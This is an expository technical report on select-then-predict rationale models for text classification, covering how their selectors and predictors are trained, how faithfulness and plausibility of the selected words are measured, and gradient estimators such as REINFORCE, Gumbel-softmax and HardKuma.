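# Select-then-predict rationale models and the claim that their explanations are faithful by construction

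## Explaining a prediction by the words it was made from

A select-then-predict model is a text classifier made of two neural networks. The first, the selector, reads a whole text and keeps a few of its words. The second, the predictor, receives only those words and outputs a label. The kept words also serve as an explanation of the label. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design, and researchers have produced variants of it ever since. The design is attractive because it seems to show which words the model used, which is hard to determine for most neural networks.

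A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It learns from examples that people have labelled. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or, in many current models, pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and does all later computation on these vectors.

A mask is a list with one entry per token, 1 for "keep" and 0 for "drop". Lei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a beer review whose writer gave the drink five stars for its look. A mask that keeps the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" has six ones in a row and zeros everywhere else. The model multiplies each token's vector by its mask entry, so the six vectors pass through unchanged and the rest become zeros. In symbols, for a text X of tokens x₁ to xₗ and a mask M,

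Z = M ⊙ X = [m₁x₁, …, mₗxₗ].

Z is the rationale: the kept tokens, which the model offers as the reason for its prediction.

### Explaining a finished model, or building the evidence in

Many explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied to a classifier after training. Gradient methods rank tokens by how much the output would shift if each token's vector changed slightly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which needs no access to the network's internals. LIME deletes random sets of words from the text and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount when it is present. Copies closer to the original text count for more in the fit. The explanation is a handful of words with their weights. The weighted sum is a second model that approximates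 the classifier on texts close to the original, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a sufficiently irregular classifier may have no good approximation of this kind.

Attention weights are numbers inside many networks that set how much each position in the text contributes to the next step of the computation, so they looked like a more direct source of explanations. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, class attention as a "joint" method and gradient scores as post-hoc, because a network learns its attention weights along with its task. But Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often had no correlation with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that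 whether attention counts as explanation depends on how explanation is defined. They also designed a diagnostic test, on which the alternative weights did badly.

The two pairs then collaborated on *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), which traces the problem to how modern networks mix their inputs. By the time the network applies attention, the vector at the position of "color" may contain information from every other token in the review. A high weight there applies to an unknown mixture, so a heat map that assigns it to "color" alone is misleading.

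A select-then-predict model applies a mask to the input itself, removing tokens before the predictor can mix them. However complicated the predictor is, it uses only the tokens that remain. Researchers call such models self-explaining, or interpretable by design.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it shows what the model's output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still gives nearly the same definitions for large language models.

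An explanation can describe a model accurately and still seem wrong to a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort internet newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME traced one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were labelled "Atheism". The three words make no sense as reasons for a judgement about religion, but they correctly identified what this classifier used, at least as far as LIME's approximation goes. A list such as "God, church, belief" would have satisfied more readers but misdescribed the model. The words LIME found also exposed a flaw in the data that the accuracy figure had hidden.

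Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Asking people to rate rationales, or comparing rationales with words that people have marked, therefore measures only plausibility.

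### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

To test faithfulness without human judges, researchers delete text and watch the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales, defined two scores for this. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the label it chose for the whole text. Then

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the rationale).

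Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure a drop in the model's confidence. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the rationale alone supports the prediction almost as well as the full text does, and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing it makes the model much less confident.

Suppose a restaurant review contains the sentence "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", and a classifier gives the whole review a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probabilities in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

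| Rationale | p(rationale alone) | p(text without it) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clause only | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Both clauses | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The first clause is enough to support the label, but deleting it has little effect because the second clause carries the same message. Only the longer rationale does well on both scores.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), from which DeYoung and colleagues took the ideas of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, defines them by how much information the words carry about the label instead of by drops in one model's confidence. A rationale is sufficient if it predicts the label as well as the whole text does, and comprehensive if the remaining words predict it worse by at least a fixed margin. The paper also requires a rationale to be compact, with few words in few separate stretches,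 because otherwise the whole text would qualify as a sufficient rationale.

### The maximum mutual information criterion

With no human marks to learn from, a selector needs some rule for which words are best. The usual one comes from information theory. Entropy, written H(Y), measures uncertainty about a label Y. If half of all reviews are positive and half negative, the uncertainty about an unread review is one bit. Suppose that a phrase Z allows the right guess nine times in ten, whichever way it points. The uncertainty that remains, H(Y|Z), is then about 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the reduction, here about 0.53 bits:

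I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

The maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion says that the best rationale is the short subset of the text with the highest mutual information with the label. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, write it as

maximise I(Y; Z) over masks m in S, where Z = m ⊙ X.

S is the set of permitted masks, which keep a limited number of tokens in a limited number of unbroken stretches. Without this limit, keeping every word would always maximize the mutual information, because adding words never lowers it.

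In practice a model cannot compute this quantity directly, so training uses cross-entropy instead. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label, averaged over the examples. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a penalty of 0.15 bits, 0.5 gives one bit, and 0.1 gives 3.3 bits. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking Free from MMI* that the lowest cross-entropy any predictor can reach from Z equals H(Y|Z). Because the data fix H(Y), the words that permit the lowest cross-entropy are also those with the highest mutual information. The equality holds for the best possible predictor, and a predictor halfway through training can be far from that.

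MMI rewards sufficiency but does little for comprehensiveness. In the restaurant review, a selector that has found the first clause gains almost nothing by adding the second. Liu and colleagues measured this effect on beer reviews in which people had marked the relevant words. They replaced a varying share of the marked words with random words from the same review and fed the result to a trained predictor. Once more than about 60% of the marked words were in place, restoring more of them lowered the cross-entropy only slowly, so training does little to make the selector find the rest.

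The label Y in these formulas normally comes from the training data, so Liu and colleagues call the approach "data-centric". It is meant to find the connection between texts and labels, whereas LIME is meant to explain an existing model's output. A phrase can be highly informative about a label even if a given model didn't use it. The criterion alone therefore doesn't ensure faithfulness, and any argument for faithfulness has to depend on the architecture.

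### The test data that recur

Most papers on these models test on the same few collections. The oldest in this line of work is a set of about 1.5 million beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, which Lei and colleagues adopted. Reviewers rate each beer from 0 to 5 stars on aspects such as appearance, smell and palate, and a classifier predicts the rating of one aspect from a text that discusses all of them. Annotators labeled each sentence in 994 reviews with the aspect it discusses, so researchers can check whether a rationale for smell comes from the sentences on smell. The ratings of different aspects have an average correlation of 63.5%, so a sentence about taste also carries information about the smell score. Later papers often turn the stars into two classes, good and bad.

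Researchers use hotel reviews in the same way, with aspects such as service, cleanliness and location. In the test portion, people have again marked words as the evidence.

ERASER gathers seven datasets with human-marked evidence. They differ enormously in length.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a clinical trial report says a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 4,761 |
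| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage is yes or no | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | Whether source texts support or refute a claim | 327 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 |
| CoS-E | Which answer to a multiple-choice common-sense question is right | 28 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 |

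Papers usually report the overlap between a model's rationale and the tokens people marked as precision, recall and F1, which all measure plausibility. Precision is the share of selected tokens that people also marked, recall is the share of marked tokens that the model selected, and F1 combines the two.

### The claim

The two parts go by many names. Lei and colleagues call the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder". DeYoung and colleagues call the selector an "encoder" and the predictor a "decoder", so "encoder" refers to different parts in two of the most important papers. Liu and colleagues call the selector an "extractor", *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) uses "explainer", and *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) pairs a "rationale selector" with a "classifier". From here on, this report uses "selector"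 and "predictor".

The papers agree much more closely on what the design achieves. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls it "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. Jain and colleagues, whose title promises faithfulness "by construction", argue that the selected snippet is a faithful explanation, however complex the predictor, because the predictor received no other text. DeYoung and colleagues regard models of this type as "inherently faithful", so they reported sufficiency and comprehensiveness only for models that give every token a graded score, and judged the select-then-predict models' rationales only by their agreement with human annotations.

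Jacovi and Goldberg warned that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it, but researchers still describe select-then-predict models as faithful by construction. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, present this faithfulness as the design's advantage over LIME and other post-hoc tools, which may highlight features that the model did not rely on. Their model replaces every unselected token with a vector of zeros, and they conclude that the prediction used the selected features. The premise is that words the selector drops cannot influence the predictor, and the conclusion is that the words it keeps explain the prediction.

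## The 2016 model: a selector and a predictor trained together

Lei and colleagues built both the selector and the predictor from recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, at each word, so the state after the last word summarizes the whole text. The two networks have separate weights and are trained using only reviews and ratings. The selector learns only from how well the predictor does with the words it keeps and from a penalty for keeping too many words or scattering them.

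### The selector

The selector is a tagger: it gives each word a probability of being kept. One recurrent network runs through the text from start to end and another from end to start. Together, their two states at a given word cover everything before and after it. For word t of a text x,

p(z_t = 1 | x) = σ(W · [forward state at t; backward state at t] + b).

Here z_t is the mask entry for word t (lowercase z is the mask, and capital Z above is the rationale). W and b are learned numbers, and σ maps any value into the range from 0 to 1. Because the states include context, a model predicting the appearance rating can give the word "red" a high probability in "a pleasant red color" and a low one in "notes of red grape".

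During training, the selector samples a mask from these probabilities. In independent selection, the simpler of two versions, it samples each word's mask value separately, so the probability of a mask is the product of the probabilities of its values. If three words have keep-probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the mask 110, which keeps the first two words and drops the third, has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.648.

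Independent flips cannot be coordinated. If either of two phrases would do, the selector has no way to keep exactly one of them, because the flip for the second phrase does not depend on how the first came out. The recurrent version adds a small third network that moves through the text from left to right and keeps track of the choices already made. Each keep-probability then depends on the earlier choices as well as on the text:

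p(z | x) = ∏ p(z_t | x, z₁, …, z_(t−1)).

This takes few extra weights. The recurrent selector in the beer experiments had 358,000 parameters and the independent one 323,000.

### The predictor and the joint cost

The predictor runs over the kept words and turns its final state into a rating. Lei and colleagues rescaled the stars to the range from 0 to 1 and treated the task as regression, so the loss is the squared difference between predicted and true rating, not the cross-entropy that later classifiers use. Adding the penalty Ω gives the cost of a mask:

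cost(z, x, y) = (predicted rating from the kept words − y)² + Ω(z).

Since the selector draws masks at random, training minimizes the expected cost, an average over all possible masks in which each counts according to its probability:

minimize Σ over training pairs (x, y) of E[cost(z, x, y)], with z drawn from the selector.

Training adjusts the weights of both networks to lower this one number, the loss. The predictor learns to make smaller errors on the rationales it receives, and the selector learns to give higher probability to masks with a low loss. A three-word text has eight possible masks, but the average beer review has 145 words and more than 10⁴³ possible masks, which is too many to evaluate. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled a few masks per review and weighted each mask's effect on the selector's update by its loss.

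### The penalty for length and breaks

The penalty, which stops the selector from simply keeping the whole review, has two terms:

Ω(z) = λ₁|z| + λ₂ Σ|z_t − z_(t−1)|.

|z| is the number of kept words. The sum counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, so it is small when the kept words form a few unbroken phrases. λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the researcher sets before training.

Take an invented ten-word review, "It had a lovely amber color and smelled quite good", with λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02.

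| Mask | Kept words | Words kept | Switches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0011100010 | "a lovely amber", "quite" | 4 | 4 | 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 |
| 0011110000 | "a lovely amber color" | 4 | 2 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 |
| 0011111110 | "a lovely amber color and smelled quite" | 7 | 2 | 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.11 |

The first two masks keep the same number of words, but the scattered one has a penalty 0.04 higher. Its total loss is lower only if keeping "quite" instead of "color" reduces the squared error by more than that. The third mask fills the gap in the first and has a slightly lower penalty, even though it keeps three more words. Whenever λ₂ is twice λ₁, as in these figures, filling a gap of up to three words lowers the penalty. Some words in a rationale may therefore be there only because they connect two others.

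The right size for the weights depends on the prediction loss. On the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004, with λ₂ twice as large. A predictor that saw the full text had a mean squared error of 0.0087, equivalent to about half a star, and a penalty of 0.08 would have far exceeded that error. With λ₁ at 0.0003, an unbroken phrase of 19 words, 13% of an average review, incurs a penalty of 0.0069, which is comparable to the error. For question retrieval, which has a different loss, they tried values from 0.008 to 0.015.

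### From a price per word to a target length

The 2016 model is trained with a fixed penalty for each word the selector keeps. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) pointed out that the size of this penalty doesn't tell a researcher how many words the trained selector will keep. To get rationales of a given length, the researcher has to train the model with several penalty weights and check the results. The penalty also applies to every kept word, however short the rationale already is, and ignores the length of the text, so keeping twenty words incurs the same penalty in a 50-word review as in a 500-word one.

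Later papers therefore state the desired length in the penalty itself. Jain and colleagues used a hinge, a term that stays at zero until the kept share of the text passes a set limit and then rises in a straight line. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* applied hinges to both the number of words and the number of breaks. Chang and colleagues penalized the absolute distance from a target share, in either direction, and Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, still use that form and describe it as widely used. Dai and Goebel squared the distance, measured in words. For a ten-word text with a target of three words, the four forms give these penalties, each multiplied by its own weight λ:

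| Form of the length term | 1 word kept | 3 words kept | 5 words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per word (Lei and colleagues) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Hinge on the share (Jain and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Absolute distance in share (Chang and colleagues) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Squared distance in words (Dai and Goebel) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The hinge penalty sets only an upper limit on rationale length. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, tested it with a selector that keeps whole sentences, and the rationales were often much shorter than the limit. The selector kept 4% of the sentences on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the limit was 20%, and 11% on MultiRC, where the limit was 25%. Their alternative penalizes the selector when its probability of keeping a sentence differs from a fixed rate,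 and on both datasets the share of sentences kept was within two percentage points of the target.

The method of length control also affected accuracy. On Evidence Inference, the dataset of trial reports, the predictor's F1 was 38.9 with the per-sentence penalty, 44.7 with the hinge and 46.3 with the fixed rate. Paranjape and colleagues concluded that the per-sentence penalty optimizes too directly for short rationales at the expense of accuracy.

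Two other solutions avoid a fixed weight on length. Bastings and colleagues let the weight change during training, raising it while the selector keeps more than the target share and lowering it while the selector keeps less. This worked with their own selector, but with the 2016 kind of selector, training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected. Chang and colleagues offered a hard rule as an alternative to their penalty. The selector scores every position and keeps one block of fixed length that starts at the highest-scoring position. This gives the exact length with nothing to tune, but the selector cannot keep two separate phrases.

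The target length for a rationale often comes from human annotations. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021), a study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, set its limit at 30% of the paragraphs of facts because that was the average share in its reference rationales. Tuning a selector this way gives it no information about which passages people marked, only a rough indication of how much they marked. The study also dropped the penalty on breaks because it did not help on this task.

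### The beer-review experiment

Lei and colleagues tested the model on BeerAdvocate reviews and checked its rationales against sentence labels. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky had collected both for *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012). They first paid crowd workers for the labels, but the results were hardly better than chance. They then hired two people who could answer questions about beer. Those two independently labeled the same 1,000 reviews and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels are therefore reliable, but they cover whole sentences, while the selector picks words.

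The correlation between aspect ratings was a bigger problem, because the selector can improve predictions by keeping sentences about the wrong aspect. To reduce the correlation, Lei and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each aspect that predicted its rating from the other four. They trained on the reviews where this regression was most wrong, such as one that rated a beer's appearance highly and everything else poorly, and stopped adding reviews when more would have made the correlation jump. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, about one in twenty of the total. They left out taste, which was still more than 50% correlated with the overall score. Later researchers have treated correlated aspects as a causal problem for the model to solve, instead of filtering the data.

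Precision is the percentage of selected words that lie in sentences about the target aspect. The comparison included two other ways of picking words. One took the terms with the highest weights in a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier over single words and word pairs. The other took the words with the highest attention weights in a neural network. The table gives precision, with the percentage of words selected in brackets.

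| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 (13) | 21.6 (7) | 24.9 (7) |
| Attention | 80.6 (13) | 88.4 (7) | 65.3 (7) |
| Independent selector | 94.8 (13) | 93.8 (7) | 79.3 (7) |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3 (14) | 95.1 (7) | 80.2 (7) |
| Recurrent selector, rebuilt by Bastings and colleagues | 94.8 (13) | 95.1 (7) | 80.5 (7) |

The recurrent selector beat attention by 7 to 16 points, and Bastings and colleagues got nearly the same figures when they rebuilt it. The recurrent selector was only slightly better than the independent one, though it learned faster. Both selectors had low precision in the first rounds of training and improved sharply after a few more. The sentence labels were not used to decide when to stop training.

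These figures show that a selector trained only on ratings, without a list of smell words, can learn which part of a review is about smell. This is a real achievement, but an easier one than it sounds. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* points out that a review often covers an aspect in a single sentence with a clear opinion, so a selector can find the right sentence from its topic alone. Words picked at random had a precision of 17.75% for appearance, because the sentences on appearance make up about 18% of the text.

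This measure of precision also counts any word in the right sentence as correct. One review contains the clause "the hop smell was excellent and enticing". A rationale consisting of "the hop smell was" would score 100% for smell without including either word of praise. Precision also doesn't account for annotated words that the selector misses, and Lei and colleagues did not report recall. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* later measured recall for a rebuilt version that sorted appearance ratings into good and bad. When the selector kept 20% of the words, it found 80% of the annotated ones.

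The rebuilt version also shows that high precision does not guarantee accurate predictions. With 10% of the words selected, precision was 86%, but the predictor classified only 82.1% of reviews correctly, compared with 87.6% for a classifier that saw the full text. The original paper reported prediction errors close to the full-text level even with few words, but its model predicted star ratings by regression, which gives the selector finer feedback than two classes do.

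### The question-retrieval experiment

The second experiment judged rationales by their usefulness for retrieval instead of by human labels. Users of the forum AskUbuntu post questions with a short title and a longer body, and the task is to rank 20 candidate questions by their similarity to a given one. Lei and colleagues gave the selector only the body, which often contains irrelevant detail. If the selector picked out the main point, retrieval should work better with the rationale than with the full body. They took performance with the title, a summary written by the user, as the upper bound.

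The score is mean average precision, which is higher when similar questions rank near the top. On the test questions, full bodies scored 53.0 and titles 60.0. The recurrent selector scored 54.6 with about 12% of the words and 55.6 with about a third of them. The independent selector's two runs scored 53.6 and 52.6, on average no better than full bodies. The paper's text gives a best score of 56.5, close to that of titles, but this is from the development questions used to choose settings, on which titles also scored 56.5. On the test questions, the best rationales closed a little over a third of the gap between bodies and titles. Some of these rationales were error messages, which rarely appear in titles but are very useful for finding the same problem elsewhere.

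This advantage over the full text disappeared in a different setup. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* recast the task as deciding whether two questions match. It also skipped the 2016 step of first training the predictor to produce titles from bodies, on the grounds that a title is a kind of rationale and could leak into the result. In this setup, the 2016 design scored 43.6 with 20% of the words, compared with 51.6 for the full body.

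## Training through a yes-or-no choice of words

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For every weight, the training program computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these gradients by working backwards from the loss and multiplying the rates of change of the steps between the loss and each weight. This works only if each step responds smoothly to small changes in its input.

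For a fixed mask, the predictor is an ordinary network and can be trained as usual. The selector is harder to train because its yes-or-no choices block the gradient from the predictor. Suppose the selector gives the word "amber" a keep-probability of 0.70. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the word if the number is below 0.70. If the draw is 0.31, the word stays, and it would also have stayed at a probability of 0.69 or 0.71. The mask entry is 1 in all three cases, so its rate of change with respect to the probability is zero, and multiplying by zero cancels any gradient from the predictor. The entry changes only when the probability falls past 0.31, where it jumps from 1 to 0.

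The expected loss is an average over masks, so it changes smoothly as the masks' probabilities change. Except in search methods that use no gradients, researchers either estimate the gradient of this average from sampled masks or replace the yes-or-no choice with a smooth one during training.

### The score-function gradient

Lei and colleagues estimated the gradient from samples. Let p(z|x) be the probability that the selector gives to mask z, and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the selector's weights. The cost of a given mask does not depend on those weights, so only the probabilities change:

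∇E[cost] = Σ cost(z) ∇p(z|x), summed over all masks z.

This sum is far too long to compute, and it is not yet an average that samples could estimate. The derivative of a logarithm fixes that. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, it follows that ∇p = p ∇log p, and

∇E[cost] = Σ p(z|x) cost(z) ∇log p(z|x) = E[cost(z) ∇log p(z|x)].

The right-hand side is an average over masks drawn from the selector. The program samples a few masks, multiplies each one's cost by the gradient of its log-probability, and averages the results. This is the score-function gradient, or REINFORCE. The cost enters only as a number, so backpropagation does not have to pass through the mask. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average however few masks the program samples.

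A one-token text shows the method's weakness. Suppose the selector keeps the token with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 if it keeps the token and 1.0 if it drops it. The selector computes the keep-probability p by applying σ to a logit. The gradient of the choice's log-probability with respect to that logit is 1 − p for keeping the token and −p for dropping it.

| Sampled choice | Cost | Gradient of log-probability | Product | Product after subtracting 0.6 from the cost |
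|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Drop | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The two products have a mean of −0.2, which is the exact gradient, since the expected cost is 1 − 0.8p and p changes by 0.25 per unit of the logit. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a value of −0.2 raises the keep-probability. But no single sample gives −0.2. A sample that keeps the token gives 0.1, which makes keeping less likely even though it is the better choice. When costs are always positive, each update makes the sampled choice less likely. The updates go in the right direction on average only because they lower the probability of bad choices more.

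Subtracting a baseline of 0.6, the average of the two costs, remedies this by making both samples give exactly −0.2 (last column). Subtracting a constant never changes the mean, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero (here 0.5 and −0.5). A baseline is the simplest control variate, a quantity with a known average that is subtracted from a noisy estimate to cancel some of the noise.

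With more tokens, a baseline cannot remove all the noise from the gradient estimate. A beer review gets one loss for the whole mask, and that loss multiplies the log-probability gradient of every word. If a mask includes a very informative phrase, the low loss also makes all the irrelevant words in that mask more likely to be selected. It takes many samples to separate the words' contributions.

A better baseline depends on the text, since some reviews are hard to classify whatever the mask. INVASE (Yoon et al., 2019) trains a third network to provide this baseline. The network predicts the label from the full input, and INVASE subtracts its log-probability from the predictor's (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021, *Have We Learned to Explain?*). The subtraction reduces the variance of the gradient without changing the objective for the selector and the predictor.

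### Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through step

A reparameterized gradient separates the randomness from the weights. The program draws noise from a fixed distribution, then computes the mask entry as a smooth function of the noise and the selector's scores, so backpropagation can pass through this function as through any other layer.

Suppose the selector gives each word a score Z₁ for keeping it and Z₀ for dropping it. The program adds to each score an independent random number G = −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. With this Gumbel noise, picking the option with the higher total is the same as sampling from the probabilities that the scores define. Picking the higher total is still a jump, however, so Gumbel-softmax uses a softmax, which turns the totals into positive shares that add up to 1:

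S₁ = exp((Z₁ + G₁)/τ) / [exp((Z₀ + G₀)/τ) + exp((Z₁ + G₁)/τ)].

S₁ is the softened mask entry, and the temperature τ sets how soft it is. Let d be the total for keeping a word minus the total for dropping it. The table gives S₁ at one value of d and the slope of S₁ at three values. The slope sets how much gradient gets through.

| Temperature | S₁ at d = 0.5 | Slope at d = 0 | Slope at d = 0.5 | Slope at d = 2 |
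|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.00000002 |

At a temperature of 5, every word receives a small, steady gradient, but most words reach the predictor at roughly half strength, so the mask is far from a yes-or-no choice. At 0.1 the mask is almost binary, but updates are erratic because near-ties produce very large gradients and clear decisions produce almost none. In *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (2019), Xie and Ermon describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance: a high temperature gives gradients with lower variance, but the objective may be far from the intended one. The usual compromise is annealing, which means starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training. Dai and Goebel, who call Gumbel-softmax a standard component of these models, lower the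 temperature exponentially from 5 to 0.1.

They also add a straight-through step, which rounds S₁ to 0 or 1 before applying the mask. The predictor therefore receives each word in full or not at all, even during training. Backpropagation treats the rounding's rate of change as 1. This biases the gradient, because it is computed as if the mask were soft while the loss is computed with a hard one.

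The one-token example shows the bias. For simplicity, the soft value here is the keep-probability itself. Suppose the cost at strength m, between 0 and 1, is 1 − 0.8m³, which again gives 1.0 for a dropped token and 0.2 for a kept one. The slope of this curve is −2.4 at m = 1 and zero at m = 0. Multiplied by 0.25, the rate at which the probability responds to the logit, these slopes give −0.6 for a kept token and 0 for a dropped one. The mean is −0.3, but the true gradient is still −0.2, and taking more samples would not remove the difference. The sign is right in this example, so training would still improve the selector, but that is not guaranteed for an arbitrary predictor.

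REBAR, an estimator that Tucker and colleagues published in 2017, combines the two approaches by using the softened mask as a control variate. It applies the score-function gradient only to the difference between the hard mask's loss and a matching soft mask's loss, which is small when the two agree. It then adds back the gradient of the soft mask's loss, which backpropagation can compute. The resulting estimate is unbiased and less noisy than the plain score-function gradient, but each sample requires running the predictor several times.

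### Choosing a fixed number of words

Gumbel-softmax can also choose between words. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, used it this way in L2X, a method for explaining a finished classifier. L2X trains a selector and a predictor together, but on the classifier's outputs instead of true labels. The researcher sets the number of words, k. The selector gives every word i a probability pᵢ, and a single draw produces

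Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ).

These numbers add up to 1 across the text, and at a low temperature nearly all of the total falls on one word. Chen and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.1. L2X makes k independent draws and gives each word its highest value across the draws. After training, L2X stops sampling and takes the k words with the highest scores.

Chen and colleagues selected ten words from each IMDB film review and passed only those to the classifier, which gave the same label as for the full review more than 90% of the time. This figure measures agreement with the classifier's original labels, about 90% of which were correct. High accuracy from a small selection also does not prove that the selection is informative. Jethani and colleagues found that L2X can classify images of handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel.

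Independent draws can land on the same word, so L2X may select fewer than k words. Ten draws from six equally likely words give about five different words on average. Xie and Ermon show this with the six-word review "read the book forget the movie". L2X was allowed ten words but selected only some of the six, and the classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52.

Their solution is to sample without replacement. The program adds Gumbel noise to each word's log-weight once and takes the k highest totals. It makes this step smooth by applying a softmax k times, each time reducing the totals of words that have already received a large share. Agreement with the classifier rose from 90.7% to 91.7% when the selector chose words, and from 82.9% to 83.2% when it chose sentences. The method still gives each word in a text a single weight, so it cannot represent a preference such as "either both words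 of this phrase or both words of that one".

The best temperature also varies with the data. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tuned L2X on several datasets. On IMDB, L2X's faithfulness score barely changed, from 83.1% at a temperature of 0.1 to 84.8% at 0.7. On HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, the score fell from 75.3% to 55.8% over the same range.

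### HardKuma: exact zeros and partial words

Bastings and colleagues looked for a random variable that allows backpropagation but can still be exactly 0 or exactly 1. They started from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b. The selector outputs an a and a b for every word, and the program computes

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), with u uniform between 0 and 1,

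t = l + (r − l)k, with l below 0 and r above 1,

h = min(1, max(0, t)).

The first line turns uniform noise into a Kumaraswamy sample. The second stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and the third sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Bastings and colleagues named the result HardKuma. With a = b = 0.5 and a range from −0.1 to 1.1, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t = −0.057, which becomes 0. A draw of 0.5 gives 0.575, which is unchanged, and a draw of 0.9 gives 1.076, which becomes 1. With these settings, a word has a 16% chance of being dropped, a 21% chance of passing at full strength and a 64% chance of passing at partial strength.

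The selector learns from the prediction loss only through partly selected words, whose h is between 0 and 1. Where clipping has set h to 0 or 1, small changes in t do not change h, so the prediction loss sends no gradient back through that word.

The length constraint works differently. The chance that a word's entry is exactly 0 has a simple formula,

P(h = 0) = 1 − (1 − q^a)^b, where q = −l/(r − l),

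so the program can add up 1 − P(h = 0) over the text to get the expected number of selected words without sampling. This total changes smoothly with a and b. Training then looks for

max over λ, min over the weights, of: prediction loss + λ(expected share selected − target share).

The multiplier λ is the weight that rises while the selector keeps too much text. In the 2016 model, by contrast, the length penalty depends on the sampled mask and influences the selector only through the noisy score-function gradient.

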